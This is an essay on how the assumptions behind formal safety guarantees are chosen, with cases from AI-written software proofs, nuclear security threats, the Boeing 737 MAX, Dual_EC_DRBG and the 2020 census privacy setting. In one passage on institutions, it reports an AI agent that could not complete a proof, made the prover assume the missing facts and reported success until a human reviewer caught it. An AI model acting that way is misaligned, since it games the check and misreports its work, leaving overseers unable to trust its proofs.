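# Who chooses the assumptions inside formal AI safety guarantees, and how

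## What a safety proof leaves to be assumed

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, or a proved upper limit on the probability that it fails to. Engineers have built such proofs for cryptographic software, for the driving rules of automated cars and for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, on which every other program on the machine relies). These proofs were rare for a long time because they took so much work. Verifying seL4 alone took about twenty person-years. AI has since reduced the work involved. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe a project by the AI company Anthropic and a partner called Theorem, in which an AI agent writes machine-checked proofs that software does not crash. The project has covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now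 deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it.

Every proof about a machine in the world relies on assumptions about that world that it does not prove, for example that the car in front will not brake harder than a certain limit, that an intruder has no help from inside, or that a pilot will react within a certain time. Someone has to choose these assumptions as part of deciding what to prove, and the reliability of the guarantee depends on how well they choose.

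### A guarantee is a conditional

Written out, a guarantee has this form:

*For every behaviour e in the set E, the system S, in surroundings that behave as e, meets the specification φ.*

The specification states precisely what counts as safe, such as no collision, no crash or no leaked key. The assumptions are in the set *E*, which contains the ways the rest of the world may behave. The theorem implies nothing about behaviour outside *E*. For example, binary search, which looks for an item by repeatedly halving a list, can be proved to find the item if the list is sorted. On an unsorted list it may miss the item, even though the proof is still correct.

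In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde writes the relation for engineering in general as an entailment. The prescribed behaviour of the machine, the assumptions about its surroundings and the known properties of those surroundings together entail the requirement, provided they are all consistent with one another. If the assumptions contradict each other, *E* is empty, and every system, even a car without brakes, is safe in every behaviour in *E*. A proof checker will still accept the theorem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification tools for a branch of cryptography, makes the general point that a proof of a vacuous or misstated theorem passes the checker but establishes nothing.

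seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a real list of assumptions. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct and that the boot code, another 1,200 lines or so, has left the machine in a proper initial state. They also assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that no device bypasses the processor to overwrite the kernel's memory. The project's engineers write that further proofs could in principle remove these assumptions, though some assumptions about the physical world would always remain for people to confirm by other means. They explain that they made these assumptions to fit the limited resources of a research project, so budget helped to set *E* even in about as pure a case as exists.

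### Proof, specification, assumption

Verified systems do fail. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of the programming newsletter Computer Things, sorts the failures by whether the error is in the proof, the specification or the assumptions.

Invalid proofs are the rarest problem, because a computer checks each step. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. For a slice of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's theorem. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Lean also lists the axioms behind a theorem, and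 the list for this one included the assumption that had failed, which was that the compiler could be trusted.

A wrong specification is harder to notice. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, and the prover established all 49,280 required statements. In the module for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote machines, the agent had swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order as a property to prove, so no proof covered it. The opening handshake also appeared to work, and the error was discovered only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

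An assumption can be false without making the proof invalid or the specification wrong. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a compression program with a proof that decompression exactly restores any data under a gigabyte. More than 105 million test runs found no memory fault in the program's own code, but they found one in Lean's runtime, the ordinary C++ layer underneath, which every Lean proof assumes is correct.

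Van Lamsweerde uses an aircraft accident to illustrate how a correct derivation can end in disaster. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in heavy rain, and two people died. Its software unlocked the spoilers and thrust reversers only on signs that the aircraft was on the ground. According to the accident report, which the University of Bielefeld reproduces, the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left one nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The two systems unlocked only after the left gear touched down. Investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions. In van Lamsweerde's account, though, the braking logic may have rested on the premise that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. That premise fails when the wheels aquaplane, because they do not turn.

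A proof checker can catch only errors in the proof. It takes a theorem, including its specification and assumptions, and checks that the conclusion follows. A person has to check whether the theorem captures what people wanted, which *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on a teaching tool for proof assistants, calls validation. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) examined two cryptographic libraries and found thirteen vulnerabilities that verification had missed. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, and four were in the specifications and proofs themselves. Both libraries come from one developer, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Some errors also fit more than one category. A notorious bug in binary search occurs when the sum of two large integers overflows, and Computer Things grants that this could be called either a wrong specification or a false assumption about integers.

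### Bounds, attackers and delays

Attempts to guarantee the safety of a machine among other agents repeatedly use three kinds of assumption. A *bound on others' behaviour* limits what other agents may do, such as the assumption that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared. A *threat model* lists the attackers a system must withstand and their means. For example, seL4's confidentiality proof covers an attacker who reads secrets from the kernel's storage, but not one who infers them from timing. A *response time* is the delay between the start of a danger and the start of the reaction, such as the assumption that an automated car begins to brake within 0.3 seconds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the driving rules of that name devised by researchers at Mobileye, gives both car figures as sample values.

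### Why nobody assumes the worst

A larger set *E* makes the guarantee cover more of what may happen. But the system then has to be safe in more circumstances, which makes it slower, more expensive or less useful.

The safe gap between two cars in one lane depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour) and the rear car brakes at a comfortable 4 metres per second squared. It needs about 112 metres to stop. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it travels at least another 56 metres before stopping. The rear car then needs a gap of about 65 metres, made up of 56 for the difference in stopping distance and 9 for a response time of 0.3 seconds at steady speed. If the front car could stop dead, the gap would have to be more than 120 metres, and the lane would carry little more than half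 as many cars. Hasuo rules out the dead stop with the example of a comet hitting the front car. This is physically possible, but nobody would hold the driver behind responsible for the crash.

If the set of assumed behaviours is widened to include everything physics permits, no driving rule can guarantee that a car avoids collision, because a car with neighbours on all sides can do nothing if they close in. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert says that a vehicle that put zero risk first might not move at all. Milder pessimistic assumptions can also reduce performance. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) compares pairs of small vehicles under different assumptions about the partner. When each vehicle assumed that the other would do the worst thing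 available, the pair's progress score fell by 0.054 ± 0.034, and in anticlockwise runs the number of stalls rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run.

The same tension arises in software. Lim and colleagues construct a small library that returns data in pieces. Its test program opens the data, reads once and closes it, and one can correctly prove that this never crashes. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte source, which is allowed, makes the library read 16 bytes past the end. *E* was too small because it contained only one pattern of use. If *E* instead included every sequence of calls, the theorem would be false even for a good library, because a client that reads before opening anything crashes the program through its own fault. Someone therefore has to decide which sequences of calls count as proper use.

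People who write assumptions therefore settle for something less extreme than the physical worst case, and they tend to call it reasonable. Measurements help them choose. Recordings of how hard drivers brake might show, say, that one stop in a hundred thousand exceeds a given figure. Whether that is rare enough to ignore is a separate judgment, which depends on how bad the resulting accident would be, what drawbacks a longer gap between cars would have, and who would bear the consequences of each.

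Small errors in a proof's description of the world can greatly weaken its guarantee over many steps. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to equip AI systems with quantitative guarantees, gives a simple formula for this effect. If a system is provably safe over *n* steps, relative to a description of the world that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, then it stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an *ε* of one in a million, that lower limit drops to 37 per cent over a million steps. The formula does not determine whether 37 per cent, or even 99, is acceptable.

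Assumptions can also reflect ideas about blame and custom. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) works out which states are unsafe when one car merges into another's lane on a highway, and encodes the merging car's duty to yield as a limit on its speed. Other limits give a substantially different boundary between safe and unsafe states, even with the same road and the same two cars. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) quotes the Mobileye researchers, who thought that a car that changes lanes only where nobody else would have to adjust would be overcautious for most societies and would block traffic. That judgement is about what people will tolerate, so braking data cannot replace it.

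### Four questions about any assumption

Each assumption raises four questions: who chose its form (the quantity or behaviour it bounds), who chose its numerical value, who checks it against the world, and who can revise it. These are asked separately because the answers often differ for the same assumption.

The crash proofs for open-source libraries hold only for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The form of this assumption is a limit on input size, and its value is 64 megabytes. Whoever runs the pipeline can raise the value by regenerating the specification and repeating the proof. People tend to argue about the value because it is a number they can negotiate, but the form may matter more. For example, a limit on how hard the front car brakes cannot account for a car that reverses, whatever the limit is. According to Hasuo, the values in the driving rules follow from traffic laws, regional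 customs and vehicle specifications, but someone still has to derive a number from these sources.

Checking assumptions takes additional effort. Van Lamsweerde recommends that engineers negate each doubtful assumption and look for circumstances in which the negation would be true. His example is a car that releases its handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this means the driver wants to leave. An air conditioner also makes the engine speed up, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when the driver doesn't want to leave. An assumption that holds today may also fail later, because the world may change in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them, in which case a safety record from earlier years would no longer support the same conclusion.

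A few kinds of institution choose the assumptions, and none is both well informed and disinterested. The company that builds a system knows it best and often holds the only detailed data on it, but a narrower assumption makes the product cheaper to build and easier to prove safe. AI agents can also use assumptions to make a proof easier. One of Philipp's agents, unable to complete a proof, inserted a command that made the prover assume the missing facts and reported success, but a human reviewer caught it. A standards committee pools what several companies know, but its members have an interest in a rule they can all meet. A regulator sees accidents across a whole industry, though it may depend on that industry for its figures, and it can expect more blame for a crash than for a useful product that never reached the market.

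Legislators seldom know anything about braking rates, but they have the authority to decide how much risk a population should bear. They also face pressure to win elections. A court gets involved only after damage has occurred and someone sues. It examines a single case in detail, relying on two parties who each want a particular answer, and its ruling may then bind people who had no part in the case. The public, including the driver in the next lane who never bought the product, bears both the risk and the burden of caution. Hardly anyone could name a deceleration in metres per second squared, but people know what they would tolerate, and others can find that out only by asking them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society's criteria for acceptable risk should ideally come from collective deliberation. In their scheme, those criteria belong to the specification. A separate description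 of the world, including assumptions about how people behave, comes from engineers, machine learning or both.

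## Attackers and reaction times in nuclear and aviation safety

Nuclear regulators and aircraft manufacturers were choosing such assumptions long before anyone proposed guarantees for AI, although their safety arguments are not mathematical proofs. A nuclear plant counts as secure if attackers bring no more than a certain force, and the Boeing 737 MAX counted as safe if its pilots reacted in a certain way. Congressional auditors have examined how the US government chose the assumption about attackers. The assumption about pilots came to light after two crashes killed 346 people.

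### The attackers a plant must repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, calls its assumed attacking force the *design basis threat*. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons, equipment and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb, and help from an insider. Each plant's owner employs private guards and writes a security plan to stop this force from destroying vital equipment and releasing radiation. The public regulation describes the force only in general terms, as "several" well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons, and the NRC keeps the details secret. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the threat is the attack that the NRC thinks plants must be ready for to give the public "adequate protection", the standard set by law, rather than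 the largest attack possible.

The NRC chose this form itself. Judges Hall and Thomas (2009) reviewed the history in *Public Citizen v. NRC*, a court challenge to the rule. In the 1960s the NRC's predecessor exempted plants from having to defend against an "enemy of the United States". The worry then was an attack from Cuba on a plant in Florida. The agency reasoned that nobody could practicably design a reactor to withstand a modern arsenal, and that defence against such enemies was the government's job. In 1977 the NRC issued the first design basis threat, without any order from Congress. It covered saboteurs with hand-held weapons and possibly inside information. The NRC added a vehicle bomb in 1994, after terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder had driven into a nuclear site, and its next revision also followed an attack.

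### How industry objections reached the threat analysts

After September 2001 the NRC's threat analysts proposed a larger attacking force, and the commissioners who head the agency approved a version of it in April 2003. The analysts don't gather intelligence. They use other agencies' reports to assess which groups have used a weapon or tactic, how often, and whether they used it in a country as stable as the United States and against a target as well guarded as a reactor. They set the number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but decided that a bigger group would be easier to detect, and that several cells like those of September 2001 would not necessarily attack a single plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict this, but that there was little intelligence on threats to nuclear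 plants.

In January 2003 the analysts sent a draft to plant owners, other federal agencies and state authorities. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, several weapons and the inclusion of a violent insider. It argued that such a large bomb was improbable and that some plants did not have enough land to keep it at a safe distance. It said one weapon would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete, and defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The Institute also argued that such weapons would be typical of an enemy of the United States, so defending against them was the government's responsibility under the old exemption.

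The analysts then cut the bomb to the size the Institute had proposed and removed some of the weapons, reasoning that terrorists had rarely used them. They kept the violent insider and one weapon that had been common in terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. The commissioners, who decide by majority vote, removed that weapon and one other. Terrorists had shown one of the two in training videos, and the other had turned up in weapons caches inside the United States. The commissioners also reduced the weight each attacker could carry, and they let plants treat an active insider as less likely if they screened employees with background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations. One commissioner classed the two weapons as those of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but questioned whether private guards could reasonably defend against them.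 The commissioners had no agreed criteria for what was reasonable.

GAO found the process generally logical. But it concluded that the NRC had created the appearance of basing the threat on what the industry thought feasible, because the analysts had adopted the industry's changes although the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis, and that they had asked the analysts to study intelligence and consult the industry at the same time because the danger was urgent. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, speaking for the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the findings shocking and the industry's influence inappropriate.

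It is unclear from the record whether the objections caused the changes, and the analysts did resist some of the objections. A comparison with the Department of Energy is more informative. The department defines the threat that its own sites holding radioactive material must be able to defend against, and it used similar intelligence to set the number of attackers. But its list included weapons that the NRC's analysts had considered and dropped. The two agencies seem to have disagreed more about what guards should have to defend against than about what terrorists could do.

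### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants by staging attacks on them. A trained team with laser weapons tries to reach the vital equipment, but it is limited to the number of attackers, weapons and explosives in the design basis threat. The exercise shows whether the plant can cope with the assumed force, but not whether real attackers would stay within those limits.

By November 2005 the NRC had tested 20 of 65 sites against the new threat. GAO staff watched the exercise at one site and called its defence "at best questionable". In two of the three mock attacks, once guards had accounted for as many attackers as the threat included, they left the outdoor posts covering a breach the attackers had made in the perimeter. The guards were relying on a planning assumption during the fight, and any additional attacker would have found the breach unguarded. The owner spent $37 million on improvements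 over the next six months, and the plant's defence was adequate when the NRC tested it again.

### The 2007 rule and attacks from the air

In 2005 Congress ordered the NRC to revise its design basis threat by public rulemaking and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attackers, large coordinated teams and threats from the air. The resulting rule, NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), covers attackers who are willing to die, several groups entering at different points, assaults by water and cyberattacks. It also removed the older text's restriction to vehicles with four-wheel drive. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted that the proposed rule would require plants to defend against other land vehicles and boats as well.

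The public sent 919 comments without knowing how many attackers the rule assumed. Several people objected that plants would not have to defend against 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of September 2001. The NRC disagreed, citing a government report that had counted four separate hijackings rather than one attack by 19 people, though it acknowledged that the FBI had counted a single act by four teams. The number stayed secret. Weapons and other details are in classified or restricted documents, which the NRC can change without a new rule as long as they fit the public wording. Its analysts compare the assumed threat with new intelligence twice a year. Congress therefore reopened the form of the assumption to public debate but left the NRC to set and check the values.

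The rule excludes attack by aircraft. The NRC held that the threat should include only what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. It refused a request from the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, for shields of steel beams and cables around reactors. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, went to court with others, including the state of New York. Public Citizen argued that the NRC had used a flawed standard of reasonableness to limit the number of attackers and had unlawfully declined to require defences against aircraft.

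In July 2009 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC. Judge Hall, writing for the majority, compared an airliner to a missile. Guards can fight people who arrive in a truck, but nobody is left to fight after an aircraft hits, and private guards do not have anti-aircraft weapons. The NRC could rely on other agencies to prevent such an attack and on emergency measures at the plant to limit the damage. It could also rely on secret information, which the law allowed it to withhold. Judge Thomas agreed about the secrecy but dissented on aircraft. He argued that a terrorist attack by airliner was undisputedly a credible threat, and that the NRC's assurance that serious damage was unlikely contradicted every study in the case record, including some the NRC had commissioned.

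The challengers also alleged that the NRC had improperly weighed cost. Earlier rulings had barred it from doing so when deciding what adequate protection requires, though it may weigh cost for measures that go further. Hall found no basis for the allegation in the record. But GAO had read the commissioners' votes on the 2003 threat, which the 2007 rule largely turned into regulation, and found that they had considered cost among other factors. A standard as loose as "reasonable" allows officials to consider cost without declaring it as a criterion.

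The NRC addressed aircraft in a separate rule, announced in February 2009. Applicants for new reactors must assess how well their designs would avoid or mitigate the effects of a large airliner's impact. The NRC described this as a margin far beyond adequate protection. However, an airliner is still not part of the force that a plant must be able to repel.

### Four seconds on the flight deck

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS read the angle from only one sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when it didn't need to, and the safety of the flight then depended on the pilots.

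Boeing took its assumption about pilots from published Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA, which certifies US aircraft, presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser (one that moves without being told to) and complete the procedure against it within four seconds. Boeing applied the same four seconds to an unwanted MCAS activation, which it assumed would look and feel like a runaway stabiliser. A panel of aviation authorities later reviewed the certification and found no studies to support the guidance. It noted that pilots in real accidents may take much longer.

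The assumed pilot reaction determined how much protection the design needed. Manufacturers class the effects of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse classes bring stricter requirements. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, act at once and follow a memorised procedure. On that basis Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, which means reduced control or more work for the crew. The House committee found that this rating did not call for redundancy such as a second sensor. On an Air Force tanker, Boeing had given MCAS at least two sensors and allowed it to move the stabiliser only once per activation. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could act repeatedly,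 and in 2016 Boeing increased the largest single movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Test pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and left its class unchanged.

Boeing used these simulator tests to check its own assumption, and they were too easy. Its engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore faced none of the stall, speed and altitude warnings that a failed sensor also sets off.

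Boeing nevertheless had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In November 2012 an engineer reported on two test pilots who had dealt with a runaway stabiliser in the simulator during a wind-up turn, a manoeuvre in which the pilot steadily tightens the turn. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the result catastrophic. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise it quickly enough. Boeing instead recorded four seconds as typical and rated the failure in that manoeuvre hazardous, one class lower. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated the ten-second result. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA worked on these documents or received copies, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the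 FAA. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer learned of the result only while preparing for an interview with the committee in 2020.

The safety argument required an upper limit on crew reaction time. The reactions of two pilots in one demanding manoeuvre can show that four seconds was a typical reaction time rather than an upper limit, but they are too small a sample to show how often crews are slow.

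### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The pilots corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again. Later in the flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

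On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew met a similar failure. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about twelve seconds after the movement started. According to the NTSB, flight data suggest that the crew then switched off the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The data also suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS lowered the nose once more. All 157 people on board died.

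Assuming a longer response time would have been safer, but the assumption was also wrong to presume a single recognisable event and a single known reaction. The pilots had several alarms, which pointed to different procedures, and a fault that kept coming back. A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They worked through three checklists and switched off the motor, but only after they had seen the pattern over several activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single one. But Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two activations that the pilot did not counter, the control column became too heavy to move.

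The FAA kept the assumption in its first response, an emergency directive issued in November 2018. The directive described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian crash followed four months later. In a draft review between the two crashes, FAA staff found gaps in what Boeing had told them about MCAS but no breach of the regulations, which had allowed the false assumption.

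In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of the 737 MAX and all other US-certified airliners to consider every alarm that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will react promptly and correctly, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might react differently. It also asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators. The NTSB wanted the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, write them into its rules and re-examine the assumptions that its guidance already allowed. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that methods for assessing human error were not "very satisfactory". The remaining recommendations concerned cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but its covering letter (NTSB, 2019) asked the FAA to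 reply within 90 days.

### A secret number and a published one

The case for keeping assumptions about attackers secret is strong, because attackers who know them can adapt. If they learned how many people the guards expected, they could bring one more. Publishing an assumed reaction time for pilots, or for drivers as regulators did later, does not carry this risk, because a broken sensor cannot adapt to it.

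Publication helped less than it might have. It allowed the panel of aviation authorities to ask what evidence supported the FAA's guidance, but they asked only after people had died. Boeing could easily have tested the four-second reaction time properly by adding the missing alarms to its simulator. It already had one result that cast doubt on the figure, but outsiders could not see it. Nobody can test the assumed number of attackers in the same way, because assaults on nuclear plants are too rare to provide a sample, so the aviation failure is harder to excuse.

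Secrecy in the nuclear case also favoured plant owners, who saw the draft threat and could object to particular weapons. State authorities saw it too, but people who lived near the plants could comment only on the general wording. GAO partly made up for this by reading the successive drafts and the commissioners' votes, interviewing three of the four commissioners who had voted, and publishing what it could without revealing the details. Auditors with that kind of access can find out how officials arrived at a secret number, even if they cannot establish that it is high enough.

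Regulators also have good reason to consult the industry. Plant owners know how much land they have, what their shielding will stop and what new defences would cost. GAO accepted that the NRC should want their views and that commissioners may decide what private guards can reasonably face. But it objected to letting the analysts who estimate the danger negotiate with the companies that pay for the defences. According to GAO, the NRC has since changed its procedure so that analysts give senior managers an initial assessment before they hear from the industry, and another branch evaluates the industry's comments first.

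One commissioner had suggested in 2003 that the design basis threat instead include the larger vehicle bomb from the analysts' earlier draft, with exemptions for plants that did not have enough land to defend against it. The exemptions would have recorded which plants could not withstand the bomb.

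## Officially chosen parameters in cryptography and the US census

Cryptographers and statisticians prove theorems that can depend on a constant or setting someone else has to supply. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a standard for a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, with its constants already filled in. In 2021 the US Census Bureau chose how much privacy people could lose when it published the results of the 2020 census. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022) discuss both cases in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* and argue that computer scientists often reduce a difficult social choice to a number, which then gets less study than the algorithm around it.

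### Two points on a curve

Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. A random number generator stores a secret number, called its state, and uses it to compute each output and then a new state.

Dual_EC_DRBG does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get another. Adding a point *P* to itself *s* times gives the point *sP*. A computer can do this quickly even when *s* has dozens of digits, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*. The standard supplies two points, *P* and *Q*. In each round the generator takes these steps:

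1. It multiplies *P* by the state and takes the x-coordinate of the resulting point, a number *r*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *r*, takes the x-coordinate, drops 16 bits and outputs the rest.
3. It multiplies *P* by *r* and takes the x-coordinate as its new state.

An outsider sees output that comes from *rQ*, but needs *rP* to predict what comes next.

Brown and Gjøsteen (2007), in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90*, proved that nobody can feasibly tell the points behind the output from random points if two mathematical problems are hard. One is to tell, given the points *qP* and *rP*, whether another point is *qrP* or an unrelated multiple of *P*. Cryptographers widely believe this is hard on suitable curves. The other, which was new, is to tell whether a point's multiplier is the x-coordinate of a point on the curve. Brown and Gjøsteen also found that when the generator drops as few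 bits as the standard allows, an attacker can distinguish its output from truly random bits. They considered this unsafe for some ciphers but harmless for making keys.

The theorem also assumes that *Q* is a random point, chosen independently of everything else. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in a 2007 conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, that the standard gave no origin for *Q*, and they showed why this mattered.

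There is always some number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. Suppose *e* is 5 and *r* in some round is 7. The generator makes its output from 7*Q* and its next state from 7*P*. An attacker who knows *e* can multiply 7*Q* by 5 to get 35*Q*, which equals 7*P* and gives the next state. In practice *e* and *r* are enormous, and the attacker also has to try the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits, which is easy for a computer. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, part of a website on the affair, 32 bytes of output are enough. The attacker can then predict the generator's later output, including secret keys.

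Calculating *e* from the published points is infeasible, but whoever produced the points could have picked *Q* and *e* first and multiplied them to get *P*. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) write in *Dual EC* that the designer could easily have done this. This does not contradict Brown and Gjøsteen's theorem, which covers only attackers to whom *Q* is a random point and so excludes anyone who built the points from a known *e*.

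### Where the points came from

According to the cryptographer Matthew Green in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the generator was developed in the early 2000s by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both gathers foreign intelligence and protects US government communications. In September 2013 the New York Times concluded from internal NSA memos leaked by Edward Snowden that the agency had eventually become the standard's sole editor and that the standard contained an NSA back door. An archived article also titled *Dual EC DRBG* quotes NIST's reply that it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". The evidence is circumstantial, since the only direct proof would be the number *e* itself, but Judson and Feigenbaum consider the sabotage almost certain.

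Some people knew of the danger before NIST issued the standard. Certicom, the cryptography company where Brown worked, applied for patents on exploiting such a back door and on avoiding it. Project Bullrun concludes from the filings that both Certicom and the NSA knew about the back door by 2005, even if the NSA had not known earlier. The application became public in July 2006, a month after the standard came out.

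Brown and Gjøsteen's remedy is to derive *Q* from the output of a secure hash function or block cipher. A secure hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can steer towards a chosen value. If the editors of a standard publish the starting text and the rule for turning the number into a point, anyone can repeat the calculation, get the same *Q*, and see that the editors did not work backwards from a known *e*. Cryptographers call such constants nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers. The starting text should also leave the editors little choice, as the first digits of pi do, because someone free to try millions of texts could search for a constant with some other hidden weakness.

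Publishing the derivation would have done no harm. The NRC can argue that knowing how many attackers a plant's guards expect would help an attacker, but keeping the origin of *Q* secret could help only someone who knew *e*. The standard included a procedure for users to generate their own points, but a user needed a reason to distrust the official ones before bothering to use it.

NIST withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG in 2014 and had outside experts review how it develops cryptographic standards. Woodage and Shumow (2018), in *An Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90A Standard*, found that the standard's other generators had received "surprisingly patchy analysis" despite their wide use, perhaps because Dual_EC_DRBG had attracted so much attention.

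### What epsilon permits

The Census Bureau made its choice in public. The law requires it to keep individual answers confidential, but it also publishes counts for areas as small as a city block. Someone who combines enough of these counts with commercial records may be able to identify the people counted. In 2010 the Bureau protected people mainly by swapping data between records, but its researchers later found that modern computers had made swapping ineffective.

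For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the counts and comes with a theorem about how much anyone can learn about one person. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single person's record, and any set *S* of results that the Bureau might publish. A method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

for every such pair of databases and every *S*, where e is about 2.718. In words, changing one person's record can make a published result at most e^*ε* times as probable. The smaller epsilon is, the stronger the guarantee and the more noise the Bureau has to add. (Dalrymple and colleagues use the same letter for an unrelated error rate.)

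Suppose a snooper thinks there is an even chance that a neighbour described herself as Hispanic on the census form. The published tables can raise the odds from 1:1 to at most e^*ε*:1. If *ε* is 1.1, e^*ε* is about 3, so the snooper can become at most 75 per cent sure. If *ε* is 19.61, the limit is about 328 million to one, and even a snooper who started with one chance in a million could become more than 99 per cent sure. These are upper limits, and it may be impossible to learn nearly that much in practice. The Bureau's version of the guarantee also allows an extra probability of one in ten billion beyond the limit.

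### From 0.25 to 19.61

When the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, it announced that policy makers, not technologists, would set the privacy-loss parameter, epsilon. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) describes how the Bureau's Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee set epsilon for an earlier product. Staff drew graphs of accuracy against privacy loss. The committee picked a value that gave enough accuracy, then tripled it so that researchers could release more from the same data without asking again.

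The same committee set the values for the census. For a 2018 rehearsal it chose an epsilon of 0.25, and a Census Bureau memo warned that the resulting data might be too inaccurate for anything but testing. The Bureau then released several rounds of demonstration data to show users how the method would affect the published figures. The Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced the April 2021 round, which included one version with an older setting and one with a much larger epsilon. The final epsilon was larger still.

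| Setting | *ε* for people | *ε* for housing | Total *ε* | e^*ε* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 test census | – | – | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| Older development setting | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 90 |
| April 2021 demonstration data | 10.3 | 1.9 | 12.2 | 199,000 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 19.61 | 328 million |

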